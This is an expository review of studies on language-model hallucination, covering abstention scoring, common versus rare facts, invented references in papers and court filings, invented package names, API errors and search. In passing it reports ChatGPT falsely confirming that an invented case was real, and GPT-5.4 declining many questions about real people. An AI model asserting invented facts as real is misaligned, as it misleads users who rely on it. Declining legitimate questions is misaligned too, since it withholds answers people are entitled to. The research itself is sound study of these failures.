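Fable gives the right answer at least 13 percentage points more often than Carbon, but it gives wrong answers to 12% of questions, compared with less than 4% for Carbon. Which model is more useful depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable scores higher at a penalty of 1, but at a penalty of 3 it would score about 43, and Carbon would beat that if its own accuracy is above roughly 50%.

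On the old question set, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a higher net score than its predecessor, Gemini 3 Pro, almost entirely because it guessed less. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* gives Gemini 3 Pro an accuracy of 54%, a hallucination rate of 88% and a net score of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro had an accuracy of 55% in a later listing by Artificial Analysis and a net score of 33, which implies a hallucination rate of about 49%.

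By contrast, Claude Fable 5.1 declined to answer less often than Fable 5. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it attempted 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 63.6%. It was also slightly more accurate, at 67.2% against 65.4%, so its net score stayed level.

Very small models can also have low rates. LFM3-1.7B ranks third on the current page, at 8%. Kalai and colleagues offer an explanation, using a question in Māori as an example. A model that knows no Māori can simply decline, while one that knows some has to judge whether it knows enough. A low rate may therefore reflect good judgment or just a habit of declining, and only the accuracy listed beside it helps distinguish the two.

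### Common and rare facts

None of these results are broken down by how common the facts are. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted PopQA questions this way in *I-CALM*. Their prompt gives 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know", so answering has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right is above 70%. The prompt also includes an instruction to give a confidence between 0 and 1, and five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence.

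If the model declines, it must then give its best guess, so the researchers can count how many of the withheld answers were right.

They compared the most popular third of the questions with the least popular third. The table shows GPT-4o mini's results per 1,000 questions, calculated from the published rates.

| | Common facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Answered, right | 427 | 170 |
| Answered, wrong | 196 | 228 |
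| Declined, best guess right | 103 | 29 |
| Declined, best guess wrong | 274 | 573 |

GPT-4o mini declined 38% of the common questions and 60% of the rare ones, so how often it declines does depend on how common the fact is. But it should have declined far more often, because 31% of its answers on common facts and 57% of its answers on rare ones were wrong. When GPT-5 mini answered questions about rare facts, it was also wrong about 53% of the time.

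Stated confidence differed much less between common and rare facts than how often the models chose to answer. On the answers GPT-4o mini gave, calibration error was 0.26 for common facts and 0.51 for rare ones. Most of these answers came with a confidence between 0.9 and 1, which suggests that the error was all overconfidence. If so, the average stated confidence was about 94% in both groups. For GPT-5 mini, calibration error rose from 0.08 for common facts to 0.25 for rare ones.

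Zong and colleagues classed facts as common or rare by the page views of the answer, not of the subject. A famous answer is easier to guess, which probably widens the gap in accuracy between common and rare facts.

The results are less encouraging on SimpleQA-Verified, a cleaned-up version of SimpleQA that is harder than PopQA. GPT-5 mini answered 74% of the questions, and 87% of those answers were wrong. With the same prompt, it answered only 56% of the PopQA questions, and 36% of those answers were wrong. The other two models in this comparison also answered a larger share of SimpleQA-Verified than of PopQA. Models therefore don't reliably decline more often on sets of questions where they are more likely to be wrong.

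Models don't seem to work out the expected score either. In a version of the prompt without the principles, GPT-5 mini's share of wrong answers barely changed when the penalty rose from 1 to 100, going from 41.8% to 42.5%. When declining earned 40 points and a right answer only 1, the model should never have answered, but it answered more than 40% of the questions. It ran with minimal reasoning, so a model with more time to think might do better.

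### Writing freely about obscure subjects

A model can avoid errors on an open question by giving fewer facts. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list every fact they could about a subject, in short statements. They measured precision, the share of statements that Wikipedia and other web pages support, and recall, the share of facts from those sources that appeared in the model's list.

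The study tested three models on 200 subjects at each of three levels of popularity, measured by the number of facts Wikidata records about each subject. The table covers the lowest and highest levels.

| Model | Precision, least popular | Precision, most popular | Recall, least popular | Recall, most popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76% | 79% | 24% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51% | 63% | 26% | 36% |
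| Llama 4 Scout | 51% | 54% | 8% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 included a much smaller share of the facts about obscure subjects than about well-known ones, but its claims were nearly as accurate. It seems to have stopped rather than add invented claims. DeepSeek V3.2 also included less about obscure subjects, but its claims were less accurate too.

GPT-5.4's result counts against the claim that models write about everything with the same confidence. Braslavski and colleagues found that GPT-5, by contrast, wrote almost as much about obscure rivers as about famous ones.

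The prompt may explain part of the difference. It suggested 50 to 100 facts for popular subjects and only 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and it instructed the models to return an empty list for an unknown subject. GPT-5.4 still had to identify the less popular subjects, but the prompt had already suggested listing fewer facts about them. The test also left out subjects with short Wikipedia articles, so even its least popular group is fairly well documented.

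Invented subjects are a clearer test because they have no support. Giordano and Razniewski made up 100, including the Valdora Strait and the Milan Flying Public Transport System. GPT-5.4 usually declined to answer, but it invented facts about 22 of them. DeepSeek V3.2 did so for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91.

A model may also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the facts it has learned. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 real people, compared with at most 16 of 100 in any other category. The researchers suspect that safety training makes it more likely to decline questions about people.

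### The cost of declining

Declining to answer loses a right answer only if the model would have been right. Most of the answers GPT-5-mini withheld on SimpleQA would have been wrong. When the prompt from Kalai and colleagues pushed it to guess, its right answers rose by 5.8 points and its wrong answers by 55.9 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right. In the I-CALM test, 27% of the answers GPT-4o mini withheld on common facts were right, compared with only 5% on rare ones. Models therefore lose fewer right answers per question declined on rare facts, which is also where they most need to decline.

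A blunt instruction can make models withhold far more correct answers. When Zong and colleagues told models to say "I don't know" if they truly didn't know, GPT-5 mini answered only 29% of PopQA questions and withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B declined almost every question. Also asking for a confidence score made models much less likely to decline too often.

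Reasoning effort can also affect how often a model answers. In *Beyond Questions*, Claude Opus 4.6 returned nothing for 90 of 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. Recall rose from 17% to 31%, while precision fell from 85% to 77%.

Declining to answer from memory does less harm when the system can search the web instead, because the user loses a little time rather than the answer. A model can also give a hedged guess, although tests that score replies only as right, wrong or declined give no credit for the hedge. If the model told the teacher that the town hall probably opened in the 1870s but that it wasn't sure, she would know to check the date before putting it in her quiz.

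## Errors in citations, package names and API details

A hedged guess doesn't help when only the exact answer works. A program fails if it calls a function by nearly the right name. If one digit is wrong in a digital object identifier (DOI, the permanent code that links to a paper online), the link leads nowhere or to a different paper.

Models often get these details wrong because the training text shows their general format many times but each specific detail only rarely. It contains millions of references, so a model learns that a reference lists authors, a year, a title, a journal and page numbers, and what each of these looks like. But the page numbers of a particular paper are arbitrary, and may appear in the training text only a few times. Package names, which programmers use to install ready-made code, are similar. A name like "csv-tools" looks right whether or not anyone has published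 a package called that.

Such details are also unusually easy to check. Catalogues list papers, public registries list packages, and official documentation lists functions with their parameters, whereas no comparable source lists the opening dates of town halls. Researchers can use these sources to test thousands of answers with little need for judgment.

Most of the studies below count errors without measuring how common the facts are, so their results fit the pattern of errors on rare facts but don't test it. In *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation*, Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) did count how often each function appears in a large collection of code. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) used a rougher measure, comparing a heavily studied topic with two less studied ones.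 Smith and colleagues similarly used the number of works on a topic to fit their S-shaped curve.

### What false references look like

In June 2025, Linardon and colleagues asked GPT-4o for six short literature reviews, each with at least 20 references. They requested one general review and one on digital treatments for each of three conditions. Major depression has a huge literature, while binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder have smaller ones. The researchers then looked up all 176 references by hand. The last two rows of the table are calculated from their counts.

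| | Major depression | Binge eating disorder | Body dysmorphic disorder |
|---|---|---|---|
| References | 68 | 60 | 48 |
| Invented | 6% | 28% | 29% |
| Real paper, some detail wrong | 34% | 28% | 50% |
| Fully correct | 60% | 43% | 21% |

The differences are large, but they come from only six reviews, and the significance tests treat references in the same review as independent, which they aren't. The narrower topic also didn't always lead to more invented references. For binge eating disorder, GPT-4o invented 46% of the references in the review of digital treatments and 17% in the general review. For body dysmorphic disorder, it invented 24% in the review of digital treatments and 32% in the general one.

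In references to real papers, some details were much less reliable than others. The DOI was wrong in 38%, the volume, issue and page numbers in 28% to 30% each, the year in 23%, the title in 16% and the author list in 15%. This is roughly the order expected from training frequency, because people who mention a paper usually name its authors and often leave out its volume and DOI. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) found a similar order in 2,793 model-written entries in BibTeX, a file format for references. Only about half of the entries were correct in every field that could be checked. Issue numbers and DOIs had the most errors, while authors and years were among the most reliable fields. However, the author score somewhat overstated accuracy because it was based only on the first author. When the full author list was checked, 310 entries failed, a third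 of which left out co-authors.

A working link is weak evidence that a reference is real. In Linardon and colleagues' test, GPT-4o invented 35 papers and gave DOIs for 33 of them. Twenty-one of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles.

Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted 100 false references from papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and classed 66 as wholly invented and 27 as mixtures of real and false details. Mixtures were only the second most common kind, though people often describe the typical false reference as a mixture of real authors, a plausible title and a wrong year or identifier. The false references range from one that gives its author as "Firstname Lastname" to a mixture that cites a real 2024 conference paper but places it at a different conference in 2023, leaves out two of its authors and adds someone who did not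 write it.

The count of 66 wholly invented references is probably too high. Ansari sorted the references alone, and he defined a wholly invented reference as one with no real part, not even its identifier. Yet he also noted that 29 of the 100 had a real identifier belonging to another paper, and he had often classed these as wholly invented. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026), which checked the reference lists of 50 surveys about language models, describes the fabrications it found as recombinations of real details. So the popular description of fabricated references as partly real seems roughly right, if a real link alone counts.

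A false reference can also spread once it is published. Ansari traced one of the 100, a supposed 2022 paper on depth estimation, to an early version of another paper, whose authors later corrected it. He suggests that a model learned the false reference from there. The NeurIPS authors could also have copied it, or two models could have invented the same paper independently. Whichever happened, each published copy makes the false reference a little more common in future training text.

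### How many reach published papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, ran by far the largest audit, covering 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four collections. They searched for each title in two large catalogues and then in Google Scholar. Some real references always fail such a search, because of typing errors or obscure sources. The researchers therefore measured the share that failed before language models came into wide use and attributed any later increase to the models, without trying to decide which individual references were invented.

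By August 2025, the increase had reached 0.39% of references on arXiv, a preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science, 0.21% on bioRxiv, a preprint server for biology, 0.27% in PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, a server used mostly by social scientists. If the trend continued to the end of the year, the four collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025. The estimate is more likely too low than too high, because a real title with the wrong authors or year counts as a match. But if real titles became harder to find after 2022 for some other reason, the estimate would count the additional unmatched references as invented.

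Three groups hand-checked the suspicious references in papers from computer science conferences. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined all 17,842 papers from three conferences on language processing in 2024 and 2025. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) looked for references in which more than half of the listed authors were wrong. Ansari's 100 references came from GPTZero, an AI-detection software company that had scanned most of the NeurIPS papers. The table also includes the re-audit of survey papers.

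| Audit | Papers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sakai and colleagues, 2024 | 7,236 | 0.3% of papers had at least one invented reference |
| Sakai and colleagues, 2025 | 10,606 | 2.6% of papers |
| Ansari, from GPTZero's scan | 4,841 | 1.1% of papers |
| *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* | 353 | 4.2% of papers had a reference with mostly wrong authors |
| *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* | 50 surveys | 0.14% of references |

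Rates of invented references look much higher when counted per paper than per reference. The papers that Sakai and colleagues studied have about 42 references each, so finding invented references in 2.6% of papers could mean that fewer than one reference in a thousand is invented. Their count is a minimum because they checked only references that mentioned arXiv or their own field's venues.

The timing strongly suggests that language models are the source. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* found no references with mostly wrong authors in the 2021 proceedings of the same conferences. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found 30 invented references in 14 papers, all from the most recent part of its data. At the field's main conference, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. Zhao and colleagues found more missing titles in subfields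 where abstracts showed more signs of AI writing (a correlation of 0.44). This evidence doesn't show where any single reference came from, because authors also copy entries from Google Scholar and reference managers, and those entries can contain mistakes.

#### False alarms

Automatic checks can greatly overstate how many references are fabricated. An earlier version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* put the share at 17%. When the researchers went back to the papers' source files, the figure fell to 0.14%, and they attributed the original figure to the way they had extracted and classified the references.

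When invented references are rare, most of the references a checker flags can be real. Suppose one reference in a thousand is invented, and a checker catches every one but also wrongly flags 1% of the real ones. Among 100,000 references, it will flag 100 invented ones and 999 real ones, so about nine flags in ten will be mistaken. Sakai and colleagues had a similar result. Their software flagged 2,950 papers, but only 295 contained an invented reference. Of the papers with one flagged reference, 5% contained an invented one, compared with 61% of those with four.

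#### What the audits can show about models

These percentages are much lower than models' own error rates, because authors find many references without AI and catch some of the invented ones. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented between 20% and 91% of the references they gave. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models on 375,440 references in 40 fields and also found widespread invention.

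The audits also can't show whether models invent more references on obscure topics, because the prompts are unknown. However, Zhao and colleagues found that when the names in an invented arXiv reference matched real researchers, those researchers had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references. This hints at a bias towards prominent researchers, similar to the bias towards well-known answers that Ni and colleagues found in questions about films and songs.

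Peer review removes few invented references. Zhao and colleagues checked the published versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had contained untraceable references, and 85% of the references they judged to be invented were still there.

### Court filings

In *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury claim against an airline, two New York lawyers relied on court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The citation for one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, had a properly formatted volume and page number that belong to a different case. When one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, ChatGPT said it was. In June 2023, Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

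Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It is a good source of examples, but it can't provide an error rate because it covers only cases in which a court noticed the problem, and nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepare with AI. It also doesn't measure how often the training text discusses the real decisions that lawyers were looking for.

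### Invented packages

In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) made the first large-scale measurement of invented package names. They gave 16 models thousands of programming tasks in Python and JavaScript. Half of the tasks came from Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. The researchers collected package names from the install commands in the 576,000 resulting code samples, and asked each model which packages its code and the task required. They then checked the names against lists from the two languages' public registries.

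The models named packages 2.23 million times, and 19.7% of the time the package didn't exist. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models, all from OpenAI, and 21.7% for the open ones. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names. Attackers can register an invented name and put malware in the package, although a later study found that only about 1% of invented names were registered within six months.

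Models often repeat the same invented package name. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back all ten times in 43% of cases and never in 39%. The sample favours repeated names, because a name that a model produces only occasionally is less likely to appear in the first run. Repeating a prompt to check the answer would still miss many of these errors. Restricting the models to their more probable tokens didn't reduce the errors, which suggests that the invented names often have high token probability.

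The models could still partly tell real names from invented ones. When the researchers asked whether a name was a valid Python package, three of the four models tested were right more than 75% of the time about names from their own code. Like the models that recognised answers they couldn't recall, they were better at judging names than at producing them. Using these judgments to correct the code lowered the share of invented names only modestly, from 16% to 13% in a DeepSeek model and from 26% to 25.5% in CodeLlama.

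About 9% of the Python package names that models invented are the names of real JavaScript packages. Simple misspellings seem to be fairly uncommon, since only 13% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one.

Spracklen and colleagues compared tasks about topics popular in the previous year with tasks about older topics, and the models invented roughly 10% more package names for the recent ones. This is the closest the study came to measuring the effect of rarity, since it didn't count how often packages appear in training text. But some recent packages may have been released after a model's training data ended, so the comparison may mix rare facts with facts missing from the data.

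#### Newer measurements

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same tasks to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. The share of packages they named that didn't exist ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. DeepSeek V3.2, the only open model, was at 4.8%, so the large gap between open and commercial models had disappeared in this group.

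The best models of 2026 therefore still have error rates of a few percent, and appear no better than GPT-4 Turbo, which had a rate of 3.6% in the 2024 study. It is less clear that models have made no progress, because the two studies collected package names differently. Churilov took them from install commands and import statements, without asking the models for lists of packages, and removed more false alarms. His models may also have seen the tasks in training, since Spracklen and colleagues had published them.

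Measured rates of invented package names depend heavily on how researchers count them. A Python package can have one name for installing it and another for using it in code. Programmers install Pillow, for example, but import it as PIL. An earlier version of Churilov's study counted some correct import names as inventions, and correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that eight models, including small open ones, invented 24.7% of the Python packages they named. Counting Python's built-in modules, which need no installation, as inventions would have raised the figure to 32.3%. Small models thus still have rates similar to those of 2024. Adding retrieved information to the prompt more than halved the rate, to 11.5%.

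All five models that Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 54 of which are one character away from a real package. In the 2024 study, by contrast, 81% of the invented names came from only one model each. Churilov didn't search any training text, but suggests that tutorials and forum posts sometimes use an informal name for a package, and that several companies train on the same pages. If so, the models made these errors because their training text contained the wrong name, not only because it had too few examples of the right one.

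### Common and rare API calls

An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions through which a program uses other software. To delete files from a cloud service, for example, a programmer must call a function by its exact name and supply the parameters it requires.

Jain and colleagues built CloudAPIBench, a set of 622 Python tasks that each require a specific function from Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services. The prompt contains the start of a program and a comment describing what the next line should do, and the model writes the call. A call counts as valid if it matches the function's documented name and parameters. The researchers also counted how often each function's name occurs in relevant files of The Stack v2, a large public collection of code.

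| Model | Over 100 occurrences | 11 to 100 | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2 3B | 84% | 37% | 12% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 89% | 57% | 25% |
| DeepSeekCoder 33B | 90% | 70% | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 79% | 39% |

This is the best evidence here that rarity matters for such details. The StarCoder2 models were trained on The Stack v2, so for them the counts come from the actual training data. For the other models, the dataset is a stand-in. The researchers also chose varied functions within each group, to make it less likely that the rare ones were simply harder to call. The counts are imperfect because unrelated functions can share a name.

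GPT-4o solved 90% of the problems in HumanEval, a test of general programming, so a lack of programming skill doesn't explain its trouble with rare functions. Model size made little difference for common functions, where GPT-4o beat the smallest model in the table by 9 points, compared with 41 points in the middle group and 27 for rare functions.

#### Adding the documentation

The obvious remedy is to show the model the documentation. In the researchers' setup, the model first writes a call, a search program uses that call to look for documentation of similar functions, and the model tries again with the result in its prompt.

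Jain and colleagues first tested which part of the documentation helps, using a search that always found the right page. StarCoder2 3B made valid calls in 42% of tasks from memory. Giving it the function's name raised this to 53%, and adding a list of the function's parameters raised it to 87%. With the full documentation, which was 13 times longer than the list, the model reached only 89%. It mostly lacked the exact names, which a line or two of text could supply.

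A real search often returns the wrong page. One test of GPT-4o imitated this by making the right page appear only half the time.

| | Over 100 occurrences | 11 to 100 | 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 94% | 79% | 39% |
| Always with documentation | 55% | 53% | 48% |
| Documentation only when needed | 94% | 82% | 55% |

Always adding documentation helped with rare functions but badly hurt common ones, because the model followed the wrong page instead of using what it had learned in training. Mallen and colleagues had seen the same effect when they added Wikipedia paragraphs to quiz questions. With StarCoder2 3B, adding documentation hurt common functions unless the search was right more than 80% of the time. All the models are from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at ignoring an irrelevant page.

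For the last row, the system added documentation only if the function didn't exist or the lowest token probability within its name was below 0.8, which the researchers used as a sign that the model was unsure. With GPT-4o, the system added documentation for 3% of the common functions and 51% of the rare ones.

For the other 49% of rare functions, GPT-4o named a function that exists and gave every part of the name a probability of at least 0.8. Only 39% of its calls to rare functions were valid, so at least 10 of those 49 percentage points, or more than one in five, were confident mistakes. For common functions, the same calculation gives at most one in fifteen. The probability of the function's name is therefore useful, but the same high value is less reliable when the function is rare. Part of the reason may be that the probability covers only the name, while many of the errors are in the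 parameters.

#### Outdated calls

Software updates cause a different problem, because they can make the most common call the wrong one. Pandas, a popular Python library for working with tables, removed its `DataFrame.append` function in 2023 after years of use. The call still appears in a lot of old code, so a model could write it with high confidence for someone whose version no longer has it. Jain and colleagues mention updates and withdrawn functions as a source of errors, but their frequency groups don't separate outdated calls from rare ones. Documentation should help with both, provided it matches the installed version.

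### HalluHard, and why search leaves errors

Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HalluHard*, tested models in longer conversations, with and without web search. Their 950 opening questions cover law, medical guidelines, research papers and programming. Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each prompt tells the tested model to cite sources for its factual claims.

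For the first three subjects, a judging program picks up to five claims from each answer, then finds and reads the cited sources, including PDFs. A claim counts as a hallucination if the source is wrong or doesn't support it. For programming, the whole answer counts as a hallucination if it contains any invented package, import, function or parameter. The table shows the hallucination rates of the two models that Fan and colleagues tested both ways.

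| | Law | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 34% | 75% | 74% | 32% |
| With web search | 36% | 53% | 49% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 84% | 86% | 26% |
| With web search | 33% | 30% | 29% | 29% |

The 75% includes true statements with the wrong source attached, so it isn't the share of research claims that were false. Without search, a model has to cite its sources from memory. The judge is also a language model. In a check of about 120 research claims, it agreed with people 97% of the time on whether the source was right and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Two people agreed with each other about as often, but the disagreements leave some room for error in the lower rates.

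On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a wrong source from 39% to 7% for Claude and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2. Even with search, 30% of Claude's claims and 52% of GPT-5.2's went beyond what their sources supported.

One reason is that the models could find a paper without reading it, because search results usually provide only a title and a short extract, and the models couldn't open linked PDFs. They could therefore cite the right paper but fill in its contents from memory or by guessing. Fan and colleagues think this partly explains the difference between the two models, since GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers while Claude more often cited encyclopedias, which are easier to read online.

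Depending on the model, between 3% and 20% of the wrong references in a first answer appeared again later in the conversation. A model that uses search can also pick up errors from the pages it finds. Some published papers now contain invented references, which a model can find and repeat.

Without search, unsupported content was also more common than wrong sources, and in programming, errors in function calls outnumbered invented packages. Fan and colleagues suggest that frequency explains both results. Many web pages repeat a paper's title or a package's name, but the details of a paper or a function may appear only in the full text or the documentation. This explanation is plausible and agrees with the parameter results from CloudAPIBench, but Fan and colleagues didn't count any training text.

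Fan and colleagues came closer to testing rarity in a separate set of 350 short questions. Some asked about real but obscure works, such as those by little-known artists in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. Others used the same wording to ask about artworks and papers that the researchers had made up. The models tended to decline the questions about invented works and to give wrong answers about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suggest that an obscure work leaves enough of a trace in the training text to prompt a guess, while an invented one leaves none. The difference may not hold for every model or subject, since Gemma 4 12B declined about as often for obscure athletes as for invented ones in the study of Polish models. Where it does hold, a model that declines to discuss an invented paper may still make up the findings of a real but rarely cited one.

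## Telling general methods from memorised details

GPT-4o solves most general programming problems, but most of its calls to rare cloud functions are invalid. This suggests that models learn methods differently from details. If so, readers can use the difference to decide which parts of an answer to check, even when the model sounds equally sure of all of them. But a model might only seem to have learned a method, because it has seen so many worked examples that most new questions closely resemble one of them.

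### Tracing answers to training documents

In principle, one could measure how much an answer depends on a training document by deleting the document, retraining the model and seeing how much less probable the answer becomes. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the effect with influence functions. The influence of a document x on an answer is roughly

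influence = −∇f · H⁻¹ · ∇L(x)

Here ∇L(x) describes how small changes to the model's parameters would change its prediction error on the document, and ∇f how the same changes would affect the log probability of the answer. H describes how the error over the whole training text curves around the current parameters. A document scores high if learning from it makes the answer more probable.

The researchers scored 5 million documents from the training text of two models from the company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They used 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions for each model. The reasoning questions were simple, such as working out (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line through two points, or solving an equation for x. One factual question asked when the Beinecke Library opened, much like the teacher's question about the town hall.

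For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents for the answer. They found it for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger one, which was given more obscure questions. For the reasoning questions, the figures were 7.4% and 0%. Missing answers don't fully explain these low figures, because for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, documents outside the top 500 contained the answer to at least one step. For slopes and equations, the researchers found only three such steps, so the comparison is weaker there.

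The influential documents for slope questions often showed how to calculate a slope, in code or as a formula. Such documents were among the 100 most influential for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A document that helped with one slope question also tended to help with the others, even when the numbers differed, while most factual questions depended on separate sets of documents. Similar formatting explains only some of this overlap, because control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but needed no reasoning mostly didn't share influential documents.

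This would explain why rarity harms a model's use of general methods less than its recall of details. Every text that calculates a slope helps the model learn the method, but only texts about the Beinecke Library help it learn the library's opening date.

The 5 million documents are a small sample of the training text, so the most influential documents for reasoning could be outside the sample. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely because the documents they found were so clearly relevant. They selected the factual and reasoning questions differently. Each model got half of its factual questions wrong, but the researchers used only types of reasoning that the model got right at least 80% of the time. The study therefore shows what models draw on when they have learned a method well, but it doesn't measure how often they learn one well.

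### Removing the weights used for recitation

If recall and reasoning depend on different documents, they may also depend on different parts of the model. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tested this by removing parts of the weights of OLMo 2 7B, an open model. They split the weights into components and measured how sensitive the average prediction error is to changes in each one. The error rises sharply when a component matters for many texts, but hardly changes when it matters for only a few. In parts of three layers, they kept the components that account for 60% of the total sensitivity and deleted the rest.

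The edit reduced the model's success at completing memorised passages from 99.9% to 3.4%. The researchers had chosen which layers to edit by how well the edit suppressed recitation, so this drop isn't surprising, and the effects on other tasks are more informative.

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95% to 106% |
| Factual questions with the source text supplied | 93% to 99% |
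| Factual questions from memory | 74% to 86% |
| Mathematics with a lot of arithmetic | 66% to 74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3% to 16% |

After the edit, the model could still reason logically but was worse at recalling facts, as one would expect if methods and details depend on partly different weights. The edit also seems to have hurt recall of rare facts most. Accuracy hardly changed for common kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% for the names of companies' chief executives. The researchers ranked these kinds of fact using a rough proxy for frequency from an earlier model, so the link between rarity and lost accuracy is less certain than the size of the drop suggests.

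Arithmetic doesn't fit the simple picture, because it is a general method and yet the edit damaged it more than factual recall. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The edited model wrote exactly the same steps as the original, correctly reaching 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't tell whether the model memorised many small sums as separate facts or does arithmetic with precise machinery that few other tasks use.

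So the separation is a matter of degree. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes knowledge and abstract skills as entangled because models learn both at once from the same text. To reduce this entanglement, the researchers trained models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text, which improved the later training in several domains.

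### Methods that work better on common inputs

A model that has properly learned multiplication should be about as accurate on 23 × 18 as on 24 × 18. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this with GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model whose training text is public. They asked it to multiply numbers below 100 by numbers up to 50, and counted how often each first number appeared in the training text.

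With two solved examples in the prompt, GPT-J got 36% of multiplication problems right. Its accuracy was 78 percentage points higher for the most common tenth of the numbers than for the least common tenth. On addition, it got 88% right and the gap was 17 points. Even the least common numbers appeared millions of times in the training data.

Some of the gap probably comes from difficulty, since common numbers are often small or round, and multiplying by 10 is easy. But difficulty can't explain much of the difference between 23 and 24, which was more than 20 points. The gap was very small when the model converted decades to years, which only requires adding a zero, so GPT-J seems to have learned that rule properly, but not multiplication.

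In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that language models follow a procedure more accurately when the task is common and when the correct output is probable text. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), they checked whether newer training methods remove these effects. They repeated some of those tests on a preview of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering.

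One test used shift ciphers, which move every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png", and with a shift of 12 it becomes "omf". Both shifts use the same method, but a shift of 13 is much more common online. In another test, models had to form acronyms from the second letter of each word instead of the first.

The older models did far better on the common version of at least some tasks. For o1, the difference nearly disappeared. It got 100% of the ordinary acronyms right and 99.9% of the second-letter ones. But a gap returned when the researchers made the tasks harder. For example, when every word in a list began with "i", o1 was clearly better at sorting the words in alphabetical order than in reverse.

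Output probability had a stronger effect. When o1 decoded ciphers, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. A model applying a familiar method may drift towards a probable answer, so a decoded sentence is more likely to be right than a decoded serial number.

Training for reasoning reduced the advantage of common tasks but didn't remove it. The o1 preview is from September 2024 and is much weaker than current models, so its error rates are out of date. It is an open question whether current models still show the same tendency on harder problems.

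### The same reasoning about common and rare subjects

Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026), in *CommonWhy*, kept the reasoning the same and changed the people, places and events, rather than the numbers or the task. They wrote general common-sense rules, such as that citizens don't need a visa to visit a museum in their own country, then filled them in with Wikidata entries to make 15,000 "why" questions. One asks why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. An acceptable answer is that An was born in 2003, after Choi took office in 1979.

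The researchers split the questions in half by how many facts Wikidata records about each subject. Both halves use the same rules. A language model judged whether each answer matched one of the accepted explanations.

| Model | Right, common subjects | Right, rare subjects | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 68.5% | 67.9% | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 60.5% | 57.1% | 3.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 43.8% | 2.4 |
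| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.4% | 39.2% | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 41.6% | 40.9% | 0.7 |

These differences are much smaller than those on plain factual questions, where GPT-4's accuracy more than halved between the most and least popular subjects. With 7,500 questions in each half, chance alone could produce the differences for o3 and DeepSeek. Comparing halves also tends to show smaller differences than comparing extremes.

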